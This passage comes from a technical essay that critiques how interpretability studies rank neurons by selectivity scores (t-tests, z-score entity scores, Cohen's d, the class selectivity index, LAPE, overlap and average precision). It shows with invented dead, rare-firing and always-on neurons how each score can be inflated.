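A neuron needs several firings to get a high t. If they all have the same strength, two firings out of ten give a t of 1.5, five give 3 and nine give 9. With ten out of ten, both standard deviations are zero and t is infinite. An ideal entity neuron would behave like this, but a neuron that responds only to position could do the same, even with an activation as small as 0.001, if the prompts for one condition are all shorter than the rest. A t-test can't rule out a consistent difference between the prompts that has nothing to do with their meaning.

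Studies that rank by t often use few prompts per condition. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for units involved in understanding other people's beliefs by comparing 10 stories about false beliefs with 10 about misleading photographs. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares grammatical with ungrammatical sentences and keeps the 1% of units with the highest t. Both studies score the values that pass from one layer to the next, not the neurons inside feed-forward layers. Those values are hardly ever exactly zero, so units like C are more likely to be a problem there than units like R.

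The syntax study also takes the absolute value of each activation before the test. This makes sense if a strongly negative value counts as a strong response, but it hides changes of sign. A unit at −2 on grammatical sentences and 2 on ungrammatical ones would show no difference.

### The entity-cell score

Yona and colleagues divide by a standard deviation twice. They first turn each activation into a baseline z-score, using 399 general prompts and an epsilon of one millionth. They then score the neuron on the prompts about one entity:

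$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \varepsilon}$$

The score is meant to find neurons that respond strongly and consistently to an entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. It divides the square of a neuron's mean z by the standard deviation across the prompts, so a neuron with a mean z of 12 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would get 144/0.5, or 288. Because the mean is squared, the score also picks up neurons that drop sharply, which is useful in gated models, where the sign is arbitrary.

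But squaring also rewards neurons for being silent. Consider a ReLU neuron that fires once in the baseline, at 1.0, and is silent on both prompts about an entity (Yona and colleagues used two per entity). Its baseline mean is 1/399, or 0.0025, and its baseline standard deviation is 0.05. Both entity prompts therefore have a z of −0.05, and the standard deviation between them is zero:

$$S = \frac{(-0.05)^2}{0 + 0.000001} \approx 2{,}500$$

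This neuron did not respond to the entity, yet its score is almost nine times that of the neuron with a mean z of 12. The strength of the baseline firing makes practically no difference because it cancels out, but more frequent baseline firing raises the score. A neuron that fires at the same strength on half of the baseline prompts has a z of −1 whenever it is silent, so if it is silent on both entity prompts, it scores a million. About a quarter of such neurons would do this by chance. A completely dead neuron has a z and a score of zero.

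This calculation applies to ReLU models such as OPT. All the models in the study are gated, so their activations are almost never exactly zero, and two prompts will rarely both give zero. However, Yona and colleagues ran the models in half precision, which stores only two or three significant digits, so two nearly equal activations can become exactly equal.

Two prompts are also too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably in any model, because two unrelated values are sometimes close together by chance. If a neuron has nothing to do with the entity and its two z-scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, it has about a 0.2% chance of scoring above 288. At that rate, about 1,000 of the 530,432 neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, the study's main model, would pass 288 by chance. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts can make the result for an individual entity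 unstable.

The results are nevertheless too consistent to be mostly luck. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same neuron ranked first for most spellings of "Barack Obama". "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" also share a top neuron, as do "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid". Two random picks from half a million neurons would almost never match. But "Troy" and "Helen of Troy" also share a top neuron, which suggests that some of these neurons respond to the last word of the name rather than to the entity. In ablation tests, 131 of the 200 top neurons passed the study's checks for a specific effect on their entity.

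For 99% of the entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues point out that this is not a consequence of the architecture, but the score may also help explain it. The researchers use prompts such as "The origin of Paris" and "The role of Paris", and record the activation at "Paris". Early layers have had little opportunity to mix in information from the preceding words, so their neurons probably take nearly the same value on both prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation between prompts then raises their rank. Ranking the same neurons by mean z alone would show how much of the pattern comes from this division.

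### Which text counts as usual

The baseline in the entity-cell study has another weakness. Yona and colleagues record baseline activations at the last token of each general prompt, such as "in" in "The Eiffel Tower is located in", while the entity activations come from names. A neuron that responds to all names could be quiet throughout such a baseline and get a high z for every entity. This does not seem to have happened often, because most of the people and places in the study have different top neurons.

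Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, deals with this by estimating every neuron's baseline mean and standard deviation separately for 20 kinds of position, which are defined by the type of token and how far into the prompt it came. The study used OpenCoder-1.5B, a SwiGLU model for program code, and its conditions were elements of Python, such as the "for" loop.

The choice of baseline changed which neurons scored highest. Wilam kept the top 5% of neurons for each language element. When Wilam merged kinds of position to make a coarser baseline, the new list typically shared only 73% to 87% of its neurons with the original, depending on which kinds were merged. Most of these coarser baselines changed the list more than a fresh set of prompts would.

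Wilam also set a lower limit on the standard deviation to keep scores from becoming extremely large, and tested how much the limit mattered. Changing it moved the scores for a language element at most 3.5% as much as drawing fresh prompts did, and typically 0.4% as much. The comparison covers all 147,456 neurons at once, so even one neuron with a score like R's 50,000 would have dominated it. Extreme inflation was therefore probably rare in this model. The result may not hold for ReLU models or for baselines of a few hundred prompts.

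Smaller distortions still occurred during training. Between an early checkpoint and the end of the main training run, the model's response to the "for" loop fell by 48% in raw units but rose by 5% in standardised units, because the neurons' standard deviations had shrunk. Wilam found that the raw response fell for 148 of the 169 language elements, while the standardised response rose for 144. Someone looking only at standardised scores would wrongly conclude that the model's activations were moving more in response to most of these elements. Wilam therefore measures the size of a response in raw units, and uses standardised scores to choose neurons and to measure how far a response is concentrated in a few of them.

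### Pruning, prose style and personality

Researchers also use standardised scores to decide which neurons to remove. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, scored the neurons of Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or programming. For the mathematics models, they compared 800 mathematics problems with 1,600 prompts from reading comprehension and everyday conversation. They averaged each neuron's absolute activation over the tokens of each prompt and took the difference between the two groups. They then divided this difference by the standard deviation over all the prompts, plus an epsilon of one millionth. They don't mention removing dead or nearly constant neurons first.

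This version of the score cannot explode. A difference between the groups is itself a source of variation across all the prompts, so the standard deviation cannot be much smaller than the difference. If a share $p$ of the prompts belongs to the target group, the score can never exceed

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

which is 2.1 when a third of the prompts are mathematics problems. In the invented grid, where one prompt in ten belongs to the condition, the limit is 3.3. E would score 3.3, C 2.6, O 1.9 and R 1.0. The gaps are much smaller than with the other scores, but C still comes out ahead of O.

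Siam and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 5% to 35% of the neurons in every layer. A dead neuron scores zero, so it stays until all the neurons with negative scores are gone, even though removing it would not change the model's output. A neuron that is useful for mathematics but even more active in conversation is removed early. The researchers recognise this second problem, noting that a neuron averaging 0.5 on the target task and 0.8 on the others can get the same score as one averaging 0.1 and 0.4, even though it is five times as active on the target task.

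The ranking still contained useful information. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of neurons cut the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 94.5% to 85.7%, and removing the same number at random did more damage. Removing about 10% of neurons, starting with the highest-scoring, made the models fail completely on their own task, while their output on the other tasks stayed fairly stable. The top tenth of the ranking therefore cannot have consisted mainly of dead or irrelevant neurons. But a tenth of a layer in the mathematics model is nearly 1,900 neurons, so the result provides little evidence about the first few dozen, the ones a researcher would examine by hand.

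*Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used Cohen's d to look for neurons related to prose style. Enkhbayar ran GPT-2 Medium on 156 overlapping segments of Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* and 153 of an imitation written by GPT-4, then compared each neuron's average activation on the two texts. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 27,122 (83%) differed significantly at the 5% level.

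With this many segments, a d of only 0.22 reaches that level, so the cut-off removes very little. The method section describes a much stricter threshold that corrects for testing so many neurons and would require a d of about 0.67, but the headline count is not based on it. Overlapping segments of one story are also not independent, which makes differences look more significant than they are. The largest difference is unclear, because the abstract gives a maximum d of 1.4 but a table lists a neuron at 3.12.

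Enkhbayar computed each neuron's activation frequency, the share of tokens on which its value exceeded 0.1, but ranked the neurons only by the absolute value of d, without filtering by frequency. Setting 50 of the high-ranking neurons to zero raised the model's score for literary style from 0.793 to 0.997. If those neurons produced the style, we would expect the score to fall. The score is a simple combination of short words, sentence length and commas, so the increase is weak evidence that the writing improved. It is also weak evidence about the ranking, since a neuron can respond to Melville's style without helping the model write like him.

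In *DPN-LE* (2026), Zheng, Yang and colleagues used Cohen's d to compare neurons' last-token activations on prompts describing someone high or low in a personality trait, such as openness. They gave two models 1,000 prompts of each kind. In the first layer they used from Llama-3-8B, between 21% and 41% of neurons, depending on the trait, had an absolute d above 0.8, a common threshold for a large effect. In the corresponding layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the range was 34% to 50%. A threshold that up to half of a layer's neurons pass does not identify neurons specific to a personality trait.

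Zheng and colleagues do not describe a filter for inactive or constant neurons, but they also require a neuron to be in the top 0.5% by the raw size of its difference, which can exclude some of them. This leaves about 70 neurons per layer in the Llama model, almost exactly 0.5% of the 14,336 in each layer. Even for the noisiest trait, at least 96% of the neurons that passed the size condition also had a large enough d, so Cohen's d removed only a few of the neurons selected by raw difference. C would fail the size condition in any layer where more than 0.5% of the neurons shift by more than 0.004.

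The selection also depends on whether a neuron must meet both conditions or only one. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) uses both conditions to find neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but keeps any neuron that passes either one. It adds Cohen's d because one extreme activation can produce a large average difference, and d does guard against that. But under this rule, with a cut-off of 1.0 for d, C's d of 4 would be enough to select it, however small its raw difference.

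*Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* (2026), which looks for neurons that respond to events in video clips, uses a score that accounts for the size of a neuron's variation. It divides the neuron's variance on clips that may contain the event by its variance on reference clips, then multiplies the result by its standard deviation on the first group. If one neuron's standard deviation rises from 0.001 on the reference clips to 0.01 on the others, and a second neuron's rises from 0.3 to 0.9, their variance ratios are 100 and 9. Their full scores are 1 and 8.1, so the second neuron ranks higher. But the multiplication doesn't reduce the score enough for a neuron like R, which scores about 3,400 if its standard deviation rises from 0.001 to 0.15.

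## Ratio and entropy scores: when a few firings look like perfect selectivity

Ratio and entropy scores are more often distorted by neurons that fire very little than by the low variance that can inflate standardised scores. They divide by a neuron's total activity, so they measure how that activity is distributed over the conditions but not how much of it there was.

### The class selectivity index

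The class selectivity index compares a neuron's mean activation in its best condition, $\mu_{max}$, with its mean over all the other conditions, $\mu_{rest}$:

$$\frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{rest}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{rest}}$$

*On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) adapted the index from neuroscience, where researchers had used similar indices for, among others, cells in the visual cortex of macaques. The paper applied it to image classifiers with ReLU, using image classes as the conditions. With ReLU, the index runs from 0, for a neuron with the same mean activation for every class, to 1, for a neuron that responds to only one class.

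For a dead neuron, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Morcos and colleagues count this as 0. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, get the same result by adding an epsilon of one ten-millionth to the denominator. The five invented neurons then score as follows:

| Neuron | Best operation | Best entity |
|---|---|---|
| R (fires rarely) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| E (entity neuron) | 0 | 1.0 |
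| O (operation neuron) | 0.54 | 0 |
| C (always on) | 0.001 | 0 |
| D (dead) | 0 | 0 |

Dead and always-on neurons don't get high scores on the index, since D and C rank at the bottom. But R ranks first for operations, well ahead of O, and ties with E for entities.

To see why, suppose a neuron fires at strength $a$ on $k$ of the ten prompts in one condition and is silent on all the others:

$$\frac{ka/10 - 0}{ka/10 + 0} = 1$$

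Both $a$ and $k$ cancel, so one weak firing gives the same score as ten strong ones. The division removes the neuron's scale, as intended, but also the number of firings.

The firings can be in different conditions. A neuron that fires equally strongly on two prompts from different operations scores 0.8, and one that fires on three prompts from three operations scores 0.64. Any ReLU neuron that fires one, two or three times in the grid therefore scores higher than O, wherever those firings are. A neuron that fires at random on 1% of prompts has about a 62% chance of firing one to three times in the grid.

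A larger epsilon would help. With an epsilon of 0.1, E scores 0.97, O 0.5 and R 0.33. But the right epsilon depends on the scale of the activations, and the index was meant to be independent of that scale.

Negative activations cause a separate problem in models with GELU or SiLU. If a neuron's mean activation is 0.010 for its best class and −0.009 over the other classes, the index is 0.019 divided by 0.001, or 19. *Feature contamination* (2024) applies a version of the index to a vision transformer with GELU. It compares the best class with the mean over all classes and uses absolute values in the denominator, which keeps the score from exceeding 1. But a neuron still scores 1 whenever its best class mean is positive and its overall mean is negative. An unselective neuron that fluctuates symmetrically around zero scores 1 about half the time.

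When Leavitt and Morcos used an activation function that allows negative values, they instead subtracted the minimum activation first, so that no value was below zero. A single extreme value can then determine the score. If O's lowest activation were −10, its means of 1.0 and 0.3 would become 11.0 and 10.3, and its index would fall from 0.54 to 0.03.

### The index on real units

The best evidence that rare firing inflates the index in practice comes from image networks. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) compared several selectivity measures on the same units of AlexNet, an early image classifier with 1,000 classes, using over 700,000 images that the network had classified correctly. In AlexNet's last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had an index above 0.9. Only 14 had a precision above 0.9, meaning that over 90%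 of the 60 images that activated the unit most belonged to one class.

The units with the highest indices had lower precision. The top unit in that layer had an index of 0.94, but only 11% of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to its favoured class. In the layer before, the top unit had an index of 0.93 and a precision of 1%.

Many units also seemed selective for more than one class. One scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among the images that activated it most was orangutans.

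Gale and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to zero activations. One unit they examined closely had zero activation on about 83% of the images, and the index depends heavily on the share of zeros in each class. They also invented data to show the extremes. A unit that responds to only one image scores 1.0, like R. A unit that is highly active on every image, but 0.1 higher on images of one class, scores only 0.06, even though that class always produces the highest activations.

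The low score is right for a neuron like C, whose shift is tiny compared with its output. But the index gives a low score to any neuron with a high baseline. If all of O's activations were 5 higher, its index would fall from 0.54 to 0.06, although the difference between operations would not change.

Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to increase the index directly, which rewarded exploiting this weakness. They describe a "degenerate solution" in which a unit stays silent on nearly all images and responds weakly to a few. One of their networks, trained on small images in ten classes, developed more units that were often silent. But when its accuracy had dropped by 5%, most of its units still responded to over 80% of the images, so sparse firing explains only part of the increase in its index.

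Stronger pressure to increase the index also produced more dead units in that network. Dead units score 0 on this index, which does no harm in a ranking but lowers the network's average, so Leavitt and Morcos recalculated the average without them.

### Dividing one variance by another

The grid allows a more direct comparison of operations and entities, made by dividing the variance of each neuron's ten operation means by the variance of its ten entity means. A high ratio suggests an operation neuron, and a ratio close to zero suggests an entity neuron.

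C and O should have the same mean for every entity, but in real data the means would differ slightly by chance. If a neuron's activation has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ from prompt to prompt, the mean of ten prompts has a variance of $\sigma^2/10$. Raising one of the ten operations by $\delta$ adds another $\delta^2/10$ to the variance between operations, so the ratio is roughly

$$\frac{\delta^2/10 + \sigma^2/10}{\sigma^2/10} = 1 + \left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

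The variance ratio is 6.4 for O, where $\delta$ is 0.7 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, and 17 for C, where they are 0.004 and 0.001. C's operation means have a variance of only 0.0000017, but the ratio is large because its entity means have a variance of 0.0000001. Here $\delta/\sigma$ is Cohen's d, so the variance ratio ranks C above O for the same reason that Cohen's d does.

This time R does not look selective. Its single firing raises one operation mean and one entity mean by the same amount, so the two variances are equal and the ratio is 1. If a neuron fires equally strongly on $k$ of the ten prompts in one row and nowhere else, the ratio is $9k/(10-k)$. Four firings give a ratio of 6, and the neuron needs five to score higher than O. D's ratio is again undefined because both of its variances are zero.

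The ratio is also noisy, since each variance rests on only ten means. If a neuron has no selectivity and its activations follow a bell curve, its ratio exceeds O's 6.4 about 0.5% of the time. In a model with 250,880 neurons, like the one Lomeli and colleagues trained, that would be about 1,300 neurons. A grid with more rows and columns would reduce this number, but it would not help with C.

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), a study of multilingual models, uses a related score called the correlation ratio, which is the variation between groups divided by the total variation and runs from 0 to 1. For operations in the grid, C would score about 0.63, O 0.39 and R 0.09. The study treats a correlation ratio as meaningful if it is above 0.1 and statistically significant. R falls just below that threshold and C is well above it.

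### LAPE with operations in place of languages

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) devised LAPE to find neurons specific to individual languages in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies it to programming languages, and the formula works just as well for operations.

1. For each operation $k$, calculate $p_k$, the share of its prompts on which the neuron's activation is above zero. (Tang and colleagues use tokens, and in gated models they look only at the gate value.)

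2. Divide each share by the sum of all the shares, so that the results add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

3. Calculate the entropy, counting $0 \ln 0$ as 0:

$$H = -\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$$

Low entropy means the neuron's firing is concentrated in a few operations. With ten operations, $H$ ranges from 0, when all the firing is in one operation, to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when the firing is spread evenly.

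R fires on one of the ten prompts for one operation, so $p_k$ is 0.1 for that operation and 0 for the others. The second step turns the 0.1 into 1, so the entropy is 0, the best possible score. C is active on every prompt, so every $q_k$ is 0.1 and the entropy is 2.30, the maximum. O is also always active, so it gets 2.30 too. For entities, E and R both score 0.

A neuron less extreme than R can also get a misleadingly good score. Suppose a good operation neuron is active on 80% of the prompts for its own operation and 5% of the prompts for each of the other nine. Its entropy is 1.44. A neuron that fires on only four prompts, each from a different operation, has an entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.39, so it ranks as more selective.

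This problem is much smaller in large samples. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language, so a neuron that fires on one token in a million, whatever the language, fires about 100 times in each and has close to the maximum entropy. But rarely firing neurons often respond to particular words, and many words occur mainly in one language. A neuron that responds to the name of a small French village would have an entropy near 0 without contributing much to the model's French. Tang and colleagues also require a minimum activation probability, which would exclude it.

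A low entropy also doesn't show what made the neuron fire. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applied LAPE to Llama and Gemma models, comparing text in Hindi and other languages with the same text rewritten in the Latin alphabet. LAPE selected largely different neurons for the two versions, whereas shuffling the words changed the selection much less. Many of the neurons selected for Hindi were apparently responding to the script.

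### Undefined or perfect

The second step is also where dead neurons cause trouble, because their shares add up to zero. tvkain, in *identify.py*, a public script that computes LAPE for English and Basque, performs this step with the following line:

```
normed_activation_probs = activation_probs / activation_probs.sum(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
```

For D, this divides zero by zero, which gives NaN ("not a number"). The script then takes logarithms of the values above zero and uses 0 for the rest, including D's NaN. The next line multiplies that 0 by the original NaN, which gives NaN again. D's entropy stays NaN until a later line sets the entropy of all neurons below an activation threshold to infinity, the worst score. Another public script, *identify threshold*, contains the same division.

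Adding an epsilon to the sum prevents the NaN, but it makes every $q_k$ for D equal to 0, and so the entropy is 0 too. Replacing a NaN entropy with 0 has the same result. Every dead neuron then gets a perfect score, and in a model like OPT, dead neurons could fill the top of the list. An epsilon in the class selectivity index also gives dead neurons a 0, but 0 is the worst score on that index.

*Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues, 2026) uses an activation threshold with LAPE because uniformly inactive neurons "achieve low entropy trivially". This wording is a little too broad, because a dead neuron has low entropy only if the code turns zero divided by zero into 0, and a rarely firing neuron has low entropy only if its firings fall in one or a few languages. A neuron that fires equally rarely in every language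 has the maximum entropy.

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, put the firing frequency back into the score itself:

$$H - \lambda \max_k p_k$$

Lower is still better, so a neuron now scores better if it fires often in at least one language, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1, R scores −0.1 and ranks above the neuron that fires on 80% of its own operation's prompts, which scores 0.64. That neuron ranks above R once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.1. When $\lambda$ exceeds 4.3, C ranks above them both because it fires on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ automatically so that the selection leaves out neurons that are active in all languages, which guards against neurons like C.

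### Differences above zero

LAPE cannot separate O from C because it uses only whether each activation is above zero. Tang and colleagues also tried a variant that replaces the share of active tokens with the mean activation. In the grid, this variant gives O an entropy of 2.19 and C an entropy of 2.30. The order is right but the gap is small, and R still ranks first with 0. In gated models, mean gate values can also be negative, and then the second step no longer produces proper shares. When Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons this variant selected in LLaMA-2, the damage spread to other languages more than it did with LAPE.

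*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of LAPE and of Zhang and colleagues' score, and compares both with a new method on the same models. The new method uses the whole distribution of a neuron's gate values in each language, including negative values. It measures the overlap between each pair of distributions, from 0 for none to 1 for identical, and selects neurons for which the distributions of one language, or a small group of languages, overlap little with the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the English neurons selected by the new method harmed the model's English, whereas removing those selected by the two older methods had no measurable effect.

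Overlap would find O. If O's activations follow a bell curve, its distribution for its own operation overlaps with the others by about 0.24. R's overlap is 0.9, because it is silent on nine of the ten prompts even for its best operation. But C's is only about 0.05, so C ranks first again. Here are the scores of the four neurons that matter for operations:

| Score | Best possible | O | R | C | D |
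|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.54 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Variance ratio | No limit | 6.4 | 1 | 17 | Undefined |
| Correlation ratio | 1 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.63 | Undefined |
| LAPE | 0 | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | Undefined, or 0 |
| Overlap | 0 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1 |

R reaches the top only with the class selectivity index and LAPE, and C only with the other three scores. D reaches the top only with LAPE, and only if the code replaces its undefined score with 0.

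The overlap study also tried five other ways of comparing distributions. Three of them, like overlap, do not depend on the scale of the activations, and they selected nearly the same neurons. The two that do depend on scale selected different ones, so the choice of measure matters in real models too. One of these two is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance values must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0.7 for O and 0.004 for C, which correctly ranks O above C, but it is in raw units, so neurons with large activations again have an advantage.

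## Rank-based scores: ties, uneven classes and tiny differences

Rank-based scores use only the order of the prompts when sorted by a neuron's activation. They don't divide by a standard deviation or by total activity, so a denominator close to zero cannot inflate them. But a dead neuron's activations are all equal, so they give no order. The order also does not show how large the differences in activation are.

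### Average precision

Average precision for an operation is calculated from a list of all the prompts, sorted from the highest activation to the lowest. The precision at each target prompt is the share of prompts up to and including it that belong to the target operation. Average precision is the mean of these values. If three target prompts come first, second and fifth, their precisions are 1, 1 and 3/5, and the average is 0.87.

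The formula in scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, the reference page for a function in a widely used Python library, treats each distinct activation value as a threshold, from high to low:

$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Here $P_n$ is the precision at threshold $n$, and $R_n$ is the recall, the share of target prompts at or above that threshold.

A neuron that ranks all the target prompts above the others scores 1. With 10 target prompts among 100, as in the invented grid, a neuron that ranks the prompts at random scores 0.14 on average, and one that ranks all the targets last scores 0.06. Both of these lower figures rise with the share of target prompts, so scores from studies with different shares are not directly comparable.

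*Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2021) used this method to find "expert units" for concepts, and others have since applied it to languages, relations and personality traits. *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used 500 texts from each of six languages and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each language. Keeping both groups makes sense in gated models, where the sign of an activation is arbitrary.

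### How the relation study uses it

Liu and colleagues used average precision to score neurons for 12 relations in two Llama-2 models. Each relation had more than 300 facts, such as companies and their chief executives or stars and their constellations. The researchers set aside 50 facts per relation for testing and turned the rest into prompts like "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". The positive prompts were the ones the model answered correctly, and there were four times as many negative prompts, drawn from other relations. A neuron that responds only to NVIDIA gets a low score because it is active on very few of the positive prompts.

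The test facts have different subjects from the facts used to find the neurons. If removing the top neurons lowers the model's accuracy on new companies, those neurons can't all be specific to the companies in the first set. Accuracy on the test facts did fall for most relations.

Liu and colleagues say that the two sets share no entities, but this can only be true of the subjects. One relation links more than 300 landmarks to their continents, and since there are at most seven continents, the same answers must appear in both sets. A neuron for Europe could therefore be mistaken for a neuron for the relation.

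A neuron's score for a relation could also reflect the type of subject. All the prompts about chief executives mention companies, while most of the negatives mention people, landmarks or other things, so a neuron that responds to companies in general would score well. (The invented grid avoids this by asking every question about the same ten countries.) Liu and colleagues examined this by using the same method to find neurons for 11 types of subject. Most of the neurons were on only a relation list or only a subject list, but in the larger model the list for chief executives overlapped clearly with the list for companies. In the smaller model, the lists for "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, and those two relations also had many subjects in common.

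The test prompts use the same templates as the other prompts, so a neuron that detects the word "CEO" would pass the test. The neurons Liu and colleagues found with English prompts usually also mattered for translated prompts, so they probably don't all respond to particular English words.

In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) used the method to look for neurons in Llama-3-8B tied to the Big Five personality traits. They used the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, with 12 as positive examples of each trait and the other 48 as negative examples. They kept the top 1,000 neurons per trait.

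Sixty prompts are few for a model with 458,752 neurons. If a neuron has no selectivity, there is a 0.64% chance that the three statements that activate it most strongly all belong to a given trait. If no neurons were selective, almost 3,000 would still have such a top three by chance, and they would score 0.49 on average, compared with 0.25 for a random order. Real selectivity could produce much higher scores, but the top 1,000 neurons would look fairly selective even without it. Harada and Hamada tested whether changing neurons affects the model, but they changed the top 30%, so their test provides little evidence about the top 1,000.

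### Ties

All 100 of D's activations are zero, so they share one threshold. At that threshold the recall is 1 and the precision is 10/100, which gives D a score of 0.10. R has two thresholds. The first includes only the target prompt on which it fires, and the second includes everything else:

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.10 = 0.19$$

A neuron that fires on $k$ of the ten target prompts and nowhere else scores $0.1 + 0.09k$. With ties grouped this way, rare firing distorts average precision much less than it distorts LAPE or the class selectivity index, which both give R a perfect score.

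The result changes if the code gives each tied prompt its own place in the list. If it keeps tied prompts in their input order and the researcher listed the target prompts first, which is a natural way to build the data, D's ten target prompts take the first ten places and D scores 1.0. If the targets come last, D gets the lowest possible score, which is also a problem for anyone who selects both the highest- and lowest-scoring neurons.

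| Treatment of ties | D | R |
|---|---|---|
| One group per value | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Input order, targets first | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Input order, targets last | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Straight line between thresholds | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Common software groups tied activations. Scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._ranking* sorts the activations and keeps one threshold per distinct value. PyTorch's *AveragePrecision*, part of the Ignite library, calls scikit-learn's function, so it treats ties the same way. Lightning AI's *Average Precision* documents the same formula for another popular library. But PerfMeas, an R package, ranks tied prompts by input order, and hand-written code that sorts the prompts and averages the precisions may do the same.

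The last row of the table shows what scikit-learn did before version 0.19. It drew a straight line between neighbouring thresholds on a plot of precision against recall and measured the area underneath. D has only one threshold, so the line runs from a precision of 1 at zero recall to 0.10 at full recall, and the area is 0.55. *Stepping away from linear interpolation* criticises this method for favouring classifiers that produce few distinct scores when negatives outnumber positives. A dead neuron is the extreme case because it produces only one score. A live neuron with a Cohen's d of 1 would score about 0.3, well below D. Current versions don't do this, but researchers who calculate the area themselves with the trapezoidal rule will get the same inflated values.

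There is no evidence that ties distorted any of these published rankings. Liu and colleagues don't say which software they used or describe a filter for inactive neurons. But Llama-2 is a gated model, and they averaged activations over tokens, so exact ties should be very rare. With grouped ties, a completely dead neuron would score 0.20 in their data, because a fifth of the prompts are positive. Most of their top neurons are in the middle layers, whereas the dead neurons in OPT and Rnj-1 were mainly in earlier ones.

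### Tiny differences

Grouping ties does not help with C. Its shift is four times its standard deviation, so nearly all the target prompts rank above the rest. If the activations follow a bell curve, C scores about 0.99. O scores about 0.8, because its larger variation puts some other prompts above some of the targets. C therefore gets the higher score, although its activation changes by only 0.2% and O's more than triples.

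No choice of software can correct this, because average precision stays the same when all of a neuron's activations shrink by a factor of a thousand. The same property lets researchers compare neurons with different activation scales.

Another common rank-based score, the area under the ROC curve, has the same weakness. It equals the probability that a random target prompt activates the neuron more than a random non-target prompt, with ties counting as half. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) shows that this score weights all ranking mistakes equally, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision measures, gives more weight to mistakes near the top. D scores 0.50 and R scores 0.55, whatever the share of target prompts, but C still scores higher than O (0.998 versus 0.95).

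In gated models, dead neurons can behave like C. Their activations are tiny but rarely equal, so a rank-based score sorts the prompts by these differences. If the differences happen to separate one operation's prompts from the rest, perhaps because those prompts share a word, a neuron that contributes almost nothing to the model can get a perfect score.

Harada and Hamada rank by the pre-activation, so a tiny difference can produce a perfect score even with ReLU. A neuron with a pre-activation of −5.0 on every target prompt and −5.1 on all the others scores 1.0, although ReLU turns both values into zero. SiLU turns them into −0.033 and −0.031. All the models in the personality study are gated, and the researchers don't report how large the activations of their selected neurons were.

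Any consistent difference is enough for a high score, including a difference in prompt length, which averaging over tokens does not remove. Each relation in the study by Liu and colleagues has its own template, so a neuron that fires only on the first token could score well for the relation with the shortest template, because its average is higher on shorter prompts. The names in the prompts also vary in length, which would blur this pattern. When Liu and colleagues drew fresh samples of negative prompts, the selected neurons changed little. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the ranking, but the same check would also keep selecting neurons like C or neurons whose average depends on prompt length.

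Rounding sometimes removes neurons like C by accident. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the values just above 2 are about 0.016 apart. All of C's activations would round to exactly 2, and C would score 0.10 like D. But if C's average were 2.006 instead of 2.000, most of its activations on target prompts would round up and most of the others would round down, so C would keep a high score.

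### Uneven classes

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, scored neurons by how well a simple rule predicts a label, such as whether a film review is positive. The rule answers "yes" when the neuron's activation is above its mean on the training examples and "no" otherwise. The predictivity score is based on the rule's accuracy on separate examples:

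$$\text{Pred} = \max(\text{Acc},\; 1 - \text{Acc})$$

The second term lets a neuron score well if its activation is low when the right answer is "yes". Wang and colleagues measured activations on 127 extra input vectors they had trained to make the model do the task. They took each neuron's best score across the 127 vectors and averaged it over five training runs.

The score depends heavily on how common each label is. In the grid, only ten prompts belong to any one operation, so always answering "no" is right 90% of the time. D never exceeds its mean, so it scores 0.90. R exceeds its mean once, on a target prompt, so it scores 0.91.

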